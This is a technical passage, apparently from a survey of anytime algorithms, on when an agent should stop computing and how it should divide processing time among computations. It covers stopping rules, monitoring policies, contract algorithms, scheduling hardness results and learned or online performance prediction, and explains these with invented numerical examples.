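Here q_i is the current quality and Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt) is the dynamic profile. The one-step rule is to continue while this estimate is positive. Suppose each second of computation reduces utility by 0.07 for the invented route planner. A run at 0.9 should stop because it cannot improve further. A run at 0.7 has an even chance of gaining 0.2, an average gain of 0.1, so it should continue. A fixed allocation would give both runs the same amount of time.

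Hansen and Zilberstein proved that the rule is optimal if calculating the estimate takes negligible time and if, once a step isn't worth taking, no step at a later time and higher quality would be either. When utility is time-separable, the second requirement holds if quality brings diminishing returns and each second of delay reduces utility by at least as much as the one before. Their proof also assumes that quality never falls.

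The reasoning has two halves. If the next step pays, continuing is right, because taking that step and then stopping is already better than stopping now. If the next step doesn't pay, the conditions ensure that none of the later steps will pay, so no sequence of them can make up the loss. Each condition rules out a different way for a later step to rescue an earlier one:

- **Diminishing returns.** An algorithm has a quality of 0.4 for its first three seconds and then jumps to 0.9 in the fourth. At a cost of 0.05 per second, the next second appears to lose 0.05, so the rule stops at once with a utility of 0.4. Running for four seconds would give 0.7.
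- **A cost that doesn't slow down.** The first second of delay incurs a single late charge of 0.3, and any further delay is free. Quality rises by 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 in successive seconds. The first second loses 0.1 overall, so the rule stops, but three seconds would gain 0.15.
- **Quality that never falls.** From a quality of 0.8, the next second leads to 1.0 or 0.5 with equal probability, and from 0.5 one more second always restores 0.8. Each second costs 0.02. The average after one second is below 0.8, so the rule stops. An agent that continued, and took the extra second if it landed on 0.5, would average 0.87. If the program saved its best answer, the bad outcome would leave it at 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the rule would correctly continue.
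- **A negligible cost of calculation.** A step gains 0.05 and costs 0.04 in delay, but working out whether to take it costs another 0.02. The agent would do better to stop without asking.

Zilberstein's 1994 version of the theorem also requires very short steps. On the curve with λ = 1 and c = 0.1, a rule with a 0.1-second lookahead correctly stops at 2.3 seconds. With a five-second lookahead, it would run for all five seconds, because that gives a higher utility than not computing at all, and end with a utility of 0.49 instead of 0.67.

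### Stopping too early

The first half of the reasoning, that continuing is right whenever the next step has a net benefit, holds for a profile of any shape. *Selecting Computations* (2012) proves more generally that whenever the one-step rule continues computing, the optimal policy does too. If the profile is accurate and the steps are the same, the rule can therefore stop too early but never too late.

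According to *Selecting Computations*, an agent tends to stop early because it often needs more than one computation to change its mind. Suppose an agent estimates that one road will take 20 minutes and another 22, and each further step of analysis can shift one estimate by at most a minute. No single step can change which road it takes, so each step looks worthless on its own, even though three steps together could change the choice.

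The ventilator decision has the same difficulty, even though the bounds tighten by a constant proportion. In the example with bounds of 0 and 1, the program favours the ventilator because the midpoint, 0.5, is above the threshold of 1/3. After 36 seconds, the gap between the bounds will be 0.5. If every position of the new bounds is equally likely, the new midpoint has only a 1 in 6 chance of being below 1/3. The first 36 seconds therefore raise expected utility by only 0.8, while 72 seconds raise it by 3.5. If each 36 seconds of delay reduces utility by 1 point, a program that looks only 36 seconds ahead will stop immediately, although calculating for 72 seconds would give a net expected gain of 1.5 points.

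Hansen and Zilberstein credit Horvitz and John Breese with noticing that the one-step estimate could mislead in bounded conditioning, because the expected improvement was flat at first and substantial later. Horvitz suggested looking further ahead, which works if the agent looks far enough. In the four-second example, that means all four seconds. Choosing a fixed allocation avoids the problem in that example, because the agent compares every stopping time on the curve. An agent that monitors its progress with a short-sighted rule can therefore do worse than one that doesn't monitor at all.

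The one-step rule can still be good enough in practice. Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* showed that evaluating each step as if it were the last is "untenable in general". But their program for the board game Othello, which chose its search steps this way, soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs used the same evaluation function.

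### A policy for running and checking

Hansen and Zilberstein's own method considers the whole of the remaining run. They assume that the agent can observe the quality of its current answer and that progress is a Markov process described by the dynamic profile. If checking quality is free, the best expected utility from quality q_i at time t is

V(q_i, t) = max { U(q_i, t), Σ_j Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt) V(q_j, t + Δt) }

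The first option is to stop, and the second is to run for one more time step. The second option uses V instead of U, so its value includes the benefit of being able to continue again. At the algorithm's maximum running time the agent has to stop, so V equals U there. Dynamic programming starts from those values and calculates V for each earlier time step, back to the start. With m quality levels and n time steps, the work grows as m²n, or 8,000 terms for a table of 20 levels and 20 steps. A designer does this calculation once, and at run time the agent only looks up the entry for its current quality and time.

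Checking isn't always free. To estimate how far a route is from optimal, for example, a program may have to compute a bound, which takes time away from improving the route. If each check costs C, the agent has to decide how much longer to run, Δt, and whether to check its answer at the end of that time or simply act on it. The recursion becomes

V_c(q_i, t) = max over Δt of the larger of:

- act without checking: Σ_j Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt) U(q_j, t + Δt)
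- check and decide again: Σ_j Pr(q_j | q_i, Δt) V_c(q_j, t + Δt) − C

Acting without checking after a Δt of zero means stopping now. A longer Δt means running without interruption.

This invented example is small enough to solve by hand. A program has a rough answer of quality 0.2 and can run for at most two seconds. In each second, a rough answer has a 50% chance of becoming a promising one of quality 0.4, and a promising answer has a 75% chance of becoming a complete one of quality 1. Utility is 100q − 20t, where q is quality and t is time in seconds, and each check subtracts 1 point.

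After one second, the program has one second left. If its answer is rough, stopping gives a utility of 20 − 20 = 0, while running on gives an average quality of 0.3 and a utility of 30 − 40 = −10, so it should stop. If its answer is promising, stopping gives a utility of 40 − 20 = 20, while running on gives an average quality of 0.85 and a utility of 85 − 40 = 45, so it should run on. The program doesn't need to check at the end because it has to stop then anyway.

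Now go back to the start. The program has four options worth comparing:

- Stop at once: 20.
- Run for one second and act: 30 − 20 = 10.
- Run for two seconds and act: the average quality is 0.575, which gives 57.5 − 40 = 17.5.
- Run for one second and check: half the time the program finds a rough answer, worth 0, and half the time a promising one, worth 45. The average is 22.5, and subtracting the check leaves 21.5.

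The best choice is to run for one second and check. A fixed allocation would stop at once, since 20 is the best of the first three options, and the one-step rule would also stop at once. Running is worthwhile here only because the program can check its progress and stop if it has made none. If checking subtracted more than 2.5 points, stopping at once would be best.

The same calculation for the other starting qualities completes the policy:

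| Current quality | At the start | After 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | run 1 s, then check | stop |
| 0.4 | run 1 s, then check | run 1 s, then act |
| 1.0 | stop | stop |

In the top row, the instruction for a rough answer changes over time. At the start, the answer still has time to become promising and then complete. After one second it can at best become promising, which isn't worth losing another 20 points. In the middle row, a program that starts with a promising answer should check after one second, because it will probably have a complete answer by then and can stop instead of running for another second.

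As C grows, the policy checks less often, and if C is large enough, the program runs for a fixed time without checking. If C is zero, the program can check at every step. Hansen and Zilberstein's method finds the best compromise between these extremes and can vary the interval between checks. For example, the program may run for a long time at first, then check frequently as it nears the point where stopping is worthwhile. They also extend the method to cases where the value of an answer depends on a changing environment that the agent can monitor. The method needs no extra conditions about diminishing returns because its recursion compares every possible continuation.

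### What a monitor can't see

The guarantee still depends on the Markov assumption and on the agent's ability to measure quality. Hansen and Zilberstein say that monitoring is only as good as the agent's estimates when it can't measure quality directly, or when quality isn't the best predictor of further progress. In *Stop! Planner Time*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes used their contextual profiles in a method that looks more than one step ahead, for planners that deal with uncertain outcomes.

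An agent's measurements may not show some differences between runs. *Knowing When to Stop Thinking* (2026) studies planners that refine an action by predicting its consequences in a learned model of the world. The predicted cost can keep improving after the action's real chance of success has peaked and begun to fall. The paper constructs pairs of problems that have identical predicted costs at every iteration but different best numbers of iterations. Any stopping rule based only on those costs must stop at the same point on both problems, so it loses some success on at least one of them. In Hansen and Zilberstein's policy table, both problems would fall in the same cell and get the same instruction, even though they need different ones. The proof is for an idealized planner that uses the same number of iterations throughout a task.

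Language models face the same trade-off when they write out their working under a deadline. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model has to decide whether to accept a simulated laboratory sample, reject it or continue working on it. The deadlines range from 2.1 to 60 seconds, and missing one triggers a fallback action with its own penalty. One optical-fibre measurement makes it about 99.98% likely that the sample is good. Accepting it is clearly right, so once the model has worked this out, more thinking only uses up time.

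Monitoring is much harder when several agents share a task. *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms* (Carlin and Zilberstein, 2011) considers agents that each run an anytime algorithm on one part of a larger problem. If any agent decides to stop, all of them stop. An agent can check its own progress, but it doesn't know how far the others have got unless they communicate, which carries a penalty. It may therefore stop when its own part is nearly perfect, even though another agent's part needed one more second. If each agent uses Hansen and Zilberstein's recursion and assumes that the others will continue, it ignores their decisions to stop. Carlin and Zilberstein proved that finding the best joint policy without communication is NP-complete, so no efficient general algorithm for it is known. The problem remains NP-hard even when each agent can check its own progress without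 penalty.

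## Dividing time among several computations

An agent often has several computations to run and only one processor. The conveyor-belt robot, for instance, may have two objects in view at once. Dean and Boddy call the problem of allocating processor time in such cases deliberation scheduling. If the agent has a profile for each computation, it can compare how much another second would improve each result.

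Dean and Boddy's algorithm is for profiles with diminishing returns. It divides time into short slices and gives each slice to the event whose profile is steepest at the amount of time the event has already received. It begins with the period just before the latest deadline and works backwards.

Suppose object A reaches the end of the belt in 3 seconds and object B in 5, and each second of analysis adds these invented amounts of expected utility:

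| | 1st second | 2nd second | 3rd second | 4th second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Object B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

After the third second, only B can still benefit, so the algorithm gives B the last two seconds, which add 6 and 4. Of the first three seconds, it then gives A two, which add 5 and 3, and B one, because B's next second adds 2 and A's adds only 1. The total is 20, which the robot can achieve by analysing A for two seconds and then B for three.

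A robot that started from the present and always chose the steepest profile would get only 18. It would analyse B, then A, then B again, and by then A would be gone. The mistake is to spend early seconds on B that should go to A, since B can still be analysed later.

With short enough slices, Dean and Boddy's schedule comes arbitrarily close to optimal. Like the one-step stopping rule, the algorithm relies on diminishing returns, so that a small gain from a computation is never followed by a larger one. It also assumes that the robot can switch between computations with negligible overhead and that the values of its responses add up. Dean and Boddy consider additivity the harder of these two assumptions to relax. If grasping A leaves the arm well placed to grasp B, the value of one response depends on the other, and separate profiles don't show this.

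### The courier's schedule

Boddy and Dean's robot courier orders its stops and plans the paths between them. It can plan later paths while travelling, so some of its planning causes no delay, but it can plan a path only before setting out on it.

For a fixed order of stops, Boddy and Dean's procedure starts with the last path and works backwards, giving each path as much planning time as is useful. For example, a robot might have to travel three 20-step paths like the one in the earlier example. Each path takes 10 seconds to plan, and 60 seconds to travel without a plan or 20 with a complete one. The robot can plan paths 2 and 3 while it travels along path 1. It has to stand still to plan path 1, but those 10 seconds save 40 seconds of travel. The whole trip takes 70 seconds instead of the 180 it would take without planning.

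Suppose the planner is slower and needs 60 seconds to plan a path completely. Standing still is no longer worthwhile, since each second of planning saves only two thirds of a second of travel. The robot should set out on path 1 without a plan and use the 60 seconds of travel to plan ahead. If it spends them all on path 2, that path will take only 20 seconds, which is too short to finish planning path 3, and the trip will take about 127 seconds. If it instead spends 36 seconds on path 2 and 24 on path 3, path 2 takes 36 seconds, just long enough to finish planning path 3, and the trip takes 116 seconds. Because shortening one path leaves less time to plan the next, it makes sense to work out the schedule backward from the last path.

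Boddy and Dean next let the robot improve the order of its stops before it plans any paths. It chooses how long to spend on this by minimising that time plus the expected time to complete the improved tour. It can't know the distances in a tour it hasn't found yet, so it assumes they are all equal. With the fast planner, three paths of d steps take 3.5d seconds in total, so shortening the average path by one step saves 3.5 seconds. Without path planning, the same change would save 9 seconds. The robot therefore gains less from improving the order of its stops when it plans paths well.

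The robot might do better still by planning its first few paths, setting off, and reordering the remaining stops on the way. There are exponentially many ways to interleave the two kinds of planning, so Boddy and Dean considered a restricted version in which the robot plans paths for some number of initial stops, then reorders the rest and plans paths for those. Their algorithm first assigns all the travel time between the initial stops to reordering. It then works backwards and moves time to path planning wherever that is expected to save more.

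### When one result feeds another

Zilberstein calls the problem of dividing time among the parts of a larger program the composition problem. One of his examples is a repair system that makes a diagnosis and then chooses a treatment. A medical program has the same structure when its diagnosis feeds a therapy planner. Suppose its two parts have these invented profiles and don't improve after 3 seconds:

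| Time spent on the part | Probability that the diagnosis is correct | Quality of therapy if the diagnosis is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 s | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 s | 0.85 | 0.90 |

If therapy for the wrong condition is worthless, the whole program's expected quality is the product of the two numbers. With 4 seconds in total, spending 1 on diagnosis and 3 on therapy gives 0.54, spending 2 on each gives 0.64, and spending 3 on diagnosis and 1 on therapy gives 0.425. The program's quality after 4 seconds is therefore 0.64, from the even split. The best splits of other totals give 0.30 after 2 seconds, 0.48 after 3, 0.72 after 5 and 0.765 after 6.

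The program as a whole does not have diminishing returns, even though each of its parts does. It produces nothing of value in the first second, because a diagnosis is useless without a therapy, and then gains 0.30 in the next second. A scheduler that gives each time slice to the program with the steepest profile might therefore never start this one.

Zilberstein solves a case in which the quality of the whole is the sum of the qualities of its parts. If the parts have profiles 1 − e^(−λ₁t) and 1 − e^(−λ₂t) and the total time is t, the first part should get

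x = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂t) / (λ₁ + λ₂)

At this split, a little more time would improve either part by the same amount. With λ₁ = 2, λ₂ = 0.5 and 4 seconds in total, the first part gets 1.35 seconds and the second gets 2.65. With only 0.5 seconds in total, the formula gives the first part 0.65 seconds, more than is available, so the best split gives it all the time. The medical program would then end with a diagnosis and no therapy, which would be a poor result. A designer therefore has to know how the parts' qualities combine, as well as the profile of each part.

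### Compiling a whole program

Compilation, in Zilberstein's sense, solves the composition problem in advance. The compiler uses the components' conditional profiles to work out the best way to divide each total running time among them, then adds code that runs each component for its share. Zilberstein's example is a speech recogniser that classifies the speaker by gender and accent, proposes possible utterances and then checks whether each is linguistically valid. Programmers can write the three components without knowing how much time the finished system will have, whereas in traditional real-time design they have to tune the components by hand to meet fixed limits.

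Zilberstein proved that it is strongly NP-complete to decide whether any split of a given total time reaches a given quality. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small.

Local compilation makes the problem manageable by optimising one module at a time. It combines a module with its immediate inputs and treats the result as a single algorithm with its own profile. If a third component scheduled the therapy, the compiler could use the combined profile of diagnosis and therapy and would only have to divide time between that pair and the scheduler.

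This finds the optimal split in time proportional to the program's size, under three conditions. A better input must never make a module's output worse, because otherwise the best result for one part might not be the best for the whole. Each module must have a limited number of inputs, which keeps each local problem small. And the program must be a tree, in which no result feeds two modules. A program breaks this last condition if, for example, it cleans up an image once and two other modules use the cleaned image to find edges and measure colours. Time spent on cleaning helps both modules, so the compiler can't choose the right amount by looking at either one alone. Zilberstein developed approximate methods for programs with shared results, but they don't guarantee the best split.

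### Contracts and interruptions

A compiled program generally needs a fixed total time in advance, because the best split depends on it. The medical program should spend 1 second on diagnosis if it has 3 seconds in total, but 2 seconds if it has 4. If it uses the 4-second split and is stopped after 3 seconds, its result has a quality of 0.40 instead of 0.48. If it is stopped after 2 seconds, it has not produced a therapy. The program is therefore a contract algorithm, even if both its parts are interruptible.

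In 1991, Stuart Russell and Zilberstein showed how to make any contract algorithm interruptible. The algorithm runs for 1 second, then starts again with 2 seconds, then 4, then 8 and so on, and when interrupted it returns the answer from the longest finished run. Reaching a given quality of answer this way takes at most four times as long as running the contract algorithm once with the right amount of time.

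To prove it, let L be the length in seconds of the longest finished run. Because the lengths double, the runs up to and including that one took 1 + 2 + 4 + … + L = 2L − 1 seconds. The next run takes 2L seconds and finishes at second 4L − 1. If the interruption comes at time t, before that run finishes, then t < 4L, so L is more than t/4. As long as more time never lowers quality, the answer is at least as good as the one the contract algorithm would have produced in a quarter of the time.

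The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes. The runs of 1, 2 and 4 seconds are complete by second 7, and the 8-second run finishes at second 15. An interruption just before second 15 leaves only the answer from the 4-second run, a slowdown of almost 15/4, or 3.75. Just before second 31, the slowdown is almost 31/8, or 3.875. How much quality this loses depends on the profile. On the earlier exponential curve that reaches 0.5 after 2 seconds, a 4-second run gives 0.75 and a 15-second run gives 0.99.

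The worst-case slowdown is called the acceleration ratio. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the ratio is b²/(b − 1), which is 4.5 for b = 1.5, 4 for b = 2 and 4.5 for b = 3. The ratio rises when b is too small because too much time goes to earlier runs, and when b is too large because an interruption can discard a very long unfinished run. In *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (1999), Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved that no sequence of runs on a single processor can have a ratio below four.

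More processors reduce the ratio. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) proves that the best possible ratio with m processors is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m. This is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten, and it approaches 1 as m grows. The optimal schedule assigns runs to the processors in turn, and each run is longer than the previous one by a constant factor.

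The ratio increases when an agent is working on several problems and doesn't know when someone will ask for an answer, or to which problem. López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014), in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*, proved that the best ratio for n problems on m processors is (n/m)((m + n)/n)^((m+n)/m). For two problems on one processor, this is 6.75. Even an agent that knew when the interruption would come could guarantee each problem only half of the time before it, so a factor of 2 in this ratio comes from not knowing which answer will be needed.

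Repeated doubling doesn't use a profile. As Bernstein and colleagues explain, an agent that knows the profile and the probabilities of different deadlines can choose run lengths that maximise its expected quality. For example, if nobody will interrupt during the first 10 seconds, the agent has no reason to begin with a 1-second run.

### Perfect profiles and hard choices

Allocating time isn't easy even with perfect profiles. Conitzer and Sandholm consider a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and needs delivery routes for its trucks in three cities by 5 a.m. It has default routes for each city, and a computer can improve them. The company knows exactly how much money any amount of computing time will save in each city.

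With 5 hours of computing, the most it can save is 2.5 units, for instance by spending 3 hours on the first city and 2 on the second. With 6 hours, it can save 4 units by spending all 6 on the third city, so the extra hour changes the whole allocation. When every profile has diminishing returns and the problems share a deadline, the best plan keeps the existing allocation and adds the extra hour to it. The third city's profile can't have diminishing returns, because the first five hours there save at most 2.5 units in total, so the sixth adds at least 1.5.

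Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the general problem is NP-complete by reducing the knapsack problem to it. The knapsack problem is to decide whether some set of items has a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most C. For each item with weight c and value v, they construct a profile that stays at zero for c steps, rises by one unit per step for v steps, and then stays flat. They ask whether C + V steps of computing can gain V units. Gaining V units takes V steps on the rising parts, which leaves C steps for the flat beginnings. Choosing which computations to start is therefore equivalent to choosing which items to pack.

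Even if an agent knows exactly how well it will do on every problem with any amount of time, it may still have no efficient general method for deciding what to work on.

In practice, the problem may not be very hard. Conitzer and Sandholm note that their proof establishes only weak NP-completeness, so there may still be algorithms that are fast when the numbers are small. If time is divided into whole steps, the agent can build a table of the best total gain for each number of steps, adding one problem at a time. For 100 problems and 1,000 steps, this takes about 50 million additions, which a modern computer can do in a fraction of a second. Nobody knows a comparable method for the general compilation problem, because that problem is NP-complete in the strong sense.

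Uncertainty about what a computation will find makes the choice harder in another way. In a second example from Conitzer and Sandholm, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites, or not dig. Finding gold is worth 5, silver 3 and copper 2, and not digging is worth 1. The robot has time to test the silver site and one other. It should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should then test for gold, since copper could not change its decision. If it doesn't, it should test for copper, which is much more likely to be there than gold. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that choosing the first test is NP-hard in general, even when each option needs at most one test and has a final value of −1, 0 or 1.

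### Planning while options expire

A related problem arises when an agent needs only one of its computations to succeed. In *Allocating Planning Effort when Actions Expire*, Shperberg, Coles and colleagues consider an agent that can reach the airport by bus or taxi and must work out the details of whichever plan it uses before leaving. The bus plan is useless if the agent finishes it after the bus has gone. In another example, two plans each need five more minutes of computation, and both expire in six minutes. The agent should spend all its time on one plan, because dividing the time equally would leave both unfinished.

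Here, a performance profile gives the probability M(t) that a computation will finish within t units of processing time. Each computation also has a deadline, which the agent may know only as a probability distribution. The aim is to maximise the probability that at least one plan is ready in time.

If the deadlines are known and the computations are independent, the probability that all of them fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities, 1 − M(t). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the agent can use −log(1 − M(t)) as the value of each computation and apply the earlier scheduling methods. If these values have diminishing returns, the agent can find an optimal schedule efficiently, but in general the problem is NP-hard even with known deadlines.

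The best allocation can change when the agent needs only one computation to succeed. Suppose two computations have the same deadline and profiles of the form 1 − e^(−λt), each with its own λ. If the profiles measure the quality of two answers that the agent needs, it should usually divide its time between them. If they instead give the probabilities of finishing two alternative plans, the chance of finishing at least one increases with the sum of the two λt terms. This sum is linear in the time given to each plan, so the agent should spend all its time on the plan with the larger λ.

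The simple method doesn't suit computations that need a long time before they have any real chance of finishing. Shperberg and colleagues developed a greedy rule for these cases. It finds the running time with the best average return for each computation, then gives the next slice of time to the computation whose average is highest. The rule can also favour computations with early deadlines, but the version that performed best in their tests gave no weight to urgency.

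They compared the methods on simulated problems with 2 to 100 computations, including some with distributions taken from a real planner's searches. The greedy rule succeeded in 77% of attempts on average, compared with 60% for the method designed for diminishing returns and 36% for giving each computation equal turns. In the six two-computation settings where they could calculate the optimal policy, the greedy rule's success rate was 3 to 7 percentage points below that policy's. But the diminishing-returns method was clearly better when its assumptions held. With known deadlines, 100 computations and exponential finishing times, it succeeded in 99% of attempts, compared with 81% for the greedy rule. They tested only scheduling and had not yet built the greedy rule into a working planner.

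A robot has to both finish its plan and carry it out before the deadline. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chef who needs a pot to prepare a meal within 15 minutes. One pot is nearby but under a stack of dishes, while another is far away but easy to pick up. The robot doesn't know how long it will take to plan the detailed movements for each option or how long the movements will take.

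Sung and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard too. They learned the distributions of planning and execution times from past runs and developed an approximate method called DP_Rerun. In navigation and manipulation tests, it performed almost as well as a tree search over possible allocations and took negligible computing time. For robots without records of past runs, they used reinforcement learning to find an allocation policy by trial and error.

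## When the profile is wrong for the problem at hand

The stopping rules and schedules described so far rely on accurate profiles. Suppose an agent has the profile with λ = 1, and each second of delay reduces its utility by 0.1. As before, it plans to stop after 2.30 seconds and expects a utility of 0.670. But λ is 0.5 for the problem it faces. Quality after 2.30 seconds is 0.684 instead of 0.900, so the agent ends up with a utility of 0.454. With the right profile, it would have run for 3.22 seconds and got 0.478, so stopping at the wrong time loses only about 0.02.

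Now suppose the agent could instead have taken a task with a guaranteed utility of 0.55. Because it expects 0.670 from the original task, it turns the guaranteed one down and ends up about 0.10 worse off. Stopping at the best time would have raised its utility only to 0.478. The wrong profile loses the agent about four times as much utility through its choice of task as through its choice of stopping time.

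The difference arises because utility is nearly flat around the best stopping time. A moderate timing error therefore loses little utility, but the flatness does not reduce the error in the forecast. If the true λ were 0.9, stopping at 2.30 seconds would lose only 0.001, but the forecast would be too high by 0.026.

An agent can also be too pessimistic. If it believes λ is 0.5 when it is 1, it expects 0.478, takes the certain 0.55 and misses out on 0.670. This mistake is harder to discover because an agent that declines a task never runs the algorithm and gets no evidence, whereas one that attempts the task may notice that the answer is worse than it expected.

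### Problems with measuring in advance

An agent's λ could become wrong just because the agent moved to a processor half as fast. Svegliato and colleagues list five drawbacks of profiles measured in advance, and one is that any change to the algorithm, the problem or the system requires measuring the profile again. This often means solving more than a thousand problems, which can take days or weeks if they are complex. For intractable problems it may be infeasible, because each run has to continue until the algorithm finishes. Even a new profile is an average over many problems and may describe the current one badly. The designer also has to guess which problems the agent will meet, so the sample comes from a predicted distribution instead of the true one.

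Building a performance profile sometimes takes less work than it might seem. Larson and Sandholm's delivery-routing problem is NP-complete, but they could record 1,000 runs because their program stopped after 250 iterations without improvement and didn't have to prove that its answer was optimal. When they tried training sets as small as 50 problems, every stopping method they tested did worse, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

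More runs can't correct a wrong guess about the distribution, and they do little to correct a misleading average. Suppose half of an agent's problems have λ = 1 and half have λ = 0.5, and its profile gives their average performance exactly. The best single running time is then 2.68 seconds, for an average utility of 0.567. This exceeds the certain 0.55, so the agent accepts every problem. Stopping each run at the best time for that problem would raise the average only to 0.574. But if the agent could tell the two kinds apart before starting, it would accept the fast ones and take the certain 0.55 instead of the slow ones, for an average of 0.610.

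### Predicting from the current run

Svegliato and colleagues do without the advance measurements and predict from the run in progress. About every tenth of a second, their program does the following:

1. It measures the quality of the current answer and adds it to a record of the run so far.
2. It fits a curve to the record.
3. It extends the curve to the latest time at which the agent might stop.
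4. It finds the point on the extended curve with the highest utility. If that is no higher than the utility of the current answer, it stops the algorithm.

The fitted curve has the form θ₁g(x + θ₂) + θ₃, where x is time and g is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the logarithm or the arctangent. A standard least-squares routine computes the three constants. Svegliato and colleagues also tested a short-sighted version that compares the current answer only with the next projected point.

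In the opening example, the agent would see a quality of 0.39 after one second when it expected 0.63. If it refitted its exponential curve to that measurement, it would get λ = 0.5 and run for 3.22 seconds. But by then it has already started the wrong task. Even if the certain task is still available and loses value only through the delay, switching to it is worthwhile only during the first 0.72 seconds. After that, the agent does better to finish the task it started.

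Svegliato and colleagues compared their method with Hansen and Zilberstein's one-step rule and dynamic-programming policy, both of which use a profile measured in advance. The table gives the average percentage of utility lost on travelling salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities, using 50 test problems of each size.

| | Prediction from the current run | Profile measured in advance |
|---|---|---|
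| Looks at the whole remaining run | 1.1–1.6% | 1.8–3.7% |
| Looks one step ahead | 14–37% | 34–57% |

Predicting from the current run does better in both rows, but looking further ahead makes a much bigger difference. The one-step rule tends to stop at the first flat stretch of a run.

The ranking was the same on two job-shop scheduling problems, in which a program assigns the tasks of many jobs to machines. The far-sighted methods reached utilities of 119 and 103 with online prediction, compared with 116 and 96 with a measured profile. The gap was wider for a simulated robot planning paths around obstacles. Online prediction scored about 88 on maps of both an office and a small mine, while the measured profile scored 79 on the office map and 56 on the mine map.

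Hansen and Zilberstein proved that their policy is optimal if the profile is exact, but the policy lost with an inexact one. Svegliato and colleagues give several reasons for the inexactness: problems differ, the sample distribution was a guess, the table divides quality and time into coarse steps, and the load on the processor and memory varies. Their experiments don't show how much each of these contributed.

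### When extrapolation fails

Extending a curve works only if the rest of the run resembles the beginning. In *Learning When to Quit*, Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2021) describe a case where the two can differ. An L-shaped robot must get past a wall with a narrow gap in the middle and a wide one at the top. The planner builds paths from random samples, so it tends to find the wide gap first and then spend time shortening the detour. If it later finds the narrow gap, the path suddenly becomes much shorter.

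Just before that jump, the record is nearly flat, and a curve fitted to it will stay nearly flat, so the agent stops. The quality measurements so far don't show that a shortcut exists. Records of other runs can at least show how often such jumps happen and when. In 20 runs on the same map, the jump came at different times, and the planner doesn't always find the narrow gap.

Sung and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is infeasible for these planners. They infer this from the shape of the profiles and didn't test Svegliato and colleagues' method. The argument is strong when the jumps are large, but a fitted curve might still work for a planner with only small jumps.

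### Learning from the history of past runs

Past runs are more useful if the agent also uses the history of the current run. Larson and Sandholm's profile trees provide separate predictions for runs with different histories. They tested the trees on 500 new routing problems and 5,000 new scheduling problems, with many different penalties per step of computation. They scored each stopping method by comparing its result with the best possible in hindsight, so a score of 1 is perfect.

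| | Routing, lowest score | Scheduling, lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Average curve | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Table with Hansen and Zilberstein's policy | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Profile tree | 0.93 | 0.99 |

All three methods did well when the penalty for computation was zero or extremely large, because the right decision was then obvious. At intermediate penalties, the table sometimes did far worse than the simple average curve, even though it contains more information and its policy monitors the run.

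The table failed because it overestimated how likely stalled runs were to improve. In the invented route-planner records, a run at 0.7 has an even chance of reaching 0.9 in the next second, which makes it worth continuing even if the extra second lowers the result's value by 0.07. If the run is stuck at 0.7, the table gives it the same even chance after every further second, so the agent keeps running the planner without any improvement. A tree can learn that a run that has been flat for some time usually stays flat.

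Larson and Sandholm also added features to the routing tree, such as how evenly the deliveries were spread over the trucks. At one cost level, this raised the score from 0.94 to 0.97, but most of the improvements were not statistically significant. Scores were already so high that there was little left to gain.

Sung and colleagues used neural networks to learn stopping policies for motion planners. After each training run, they found the moment at which stopping would have given the highest utility. They labelled every earlier moment "continue" and every later one "stop", then trained networks to reproduce the labels. One network received hand-picked features, including the current rate of improvement and how long quality had been flat, while a recurrent network received the whole history.

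They also built a table like Hansen and Zilberstein's. Adding the rate of improvement and the length of the flat stretch made its predictions much more accurate, but estimating the larger table took more than a day, compared with 11 seconds for quality and time alone, so they added only the previous quality for the main tests.

The tests used three planners and five kinds of environment. For one planner, when quality mattered most, the recurrent network reached an average utility of 0.670, compared with 0.677 for perfect hindsight and 0.575 for stopping every run at the same time. When time mattered most, the recurrent network scored 0.074, the fixed stopping time scored 0.072, and the table fell to 0.031. A fixed stopping time is hard to beat when the agent should stop early on almost every problem.

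All these policies need an estimate of the shortest possible path's length to measure the quality of the current path. Sung and colleagues trained another network to estimate this length from a picture of the map. In one environment, the table-based method reached a utility of 0.63 when given the true shortest length, 0.58 with the network's estimate, and only 0.39 with the straight-line distance. A good stopping policy can therefore fail because its estimate of the current answer's quality is wrong.

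### Predicting before the run starts

To avoid accepting the wrong task, the agent needs to predict its performance before it begins, which it can do from features of the problem that are quick to calculate. Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012) studied this approach in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* for travelling salesman problems, mixed integer programming, and satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

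They ran each algorithm on many problems, recorded the running times, and trained a model to predict the logarithm of the time from the features. On a log scale, predicting 2 seconds for a 1-second run is as large an error as predicting 2 hours for a 1-hour run, which keeps a few very long runs from dominating. They assembled 138 features for SAT, 121 for mixed integer programs and 64 for travelling salesman problems. Earlier work had found that five to ten features often predict about as well as the full set.

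Some of the features come from short trial runs of a search algorithm. These runs combine the two approaches, since the agent briefly observes the algorithm before deciding whether to commit to the problem.

Hutter and colleagues also deal with runs that are too long to finish. Researchers usually stop such runs at a time limit, so they know only that the full running time is longer. Treating these runs as if they had finished at the limit makes hard problems look easier than they are. Survival analysis, which statisticians use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, can account for the unfinished runs correctly. Adding it improved Hutter and colleagues' best model. This partly answers the objection that nobody can measure a profile on intractable problems.

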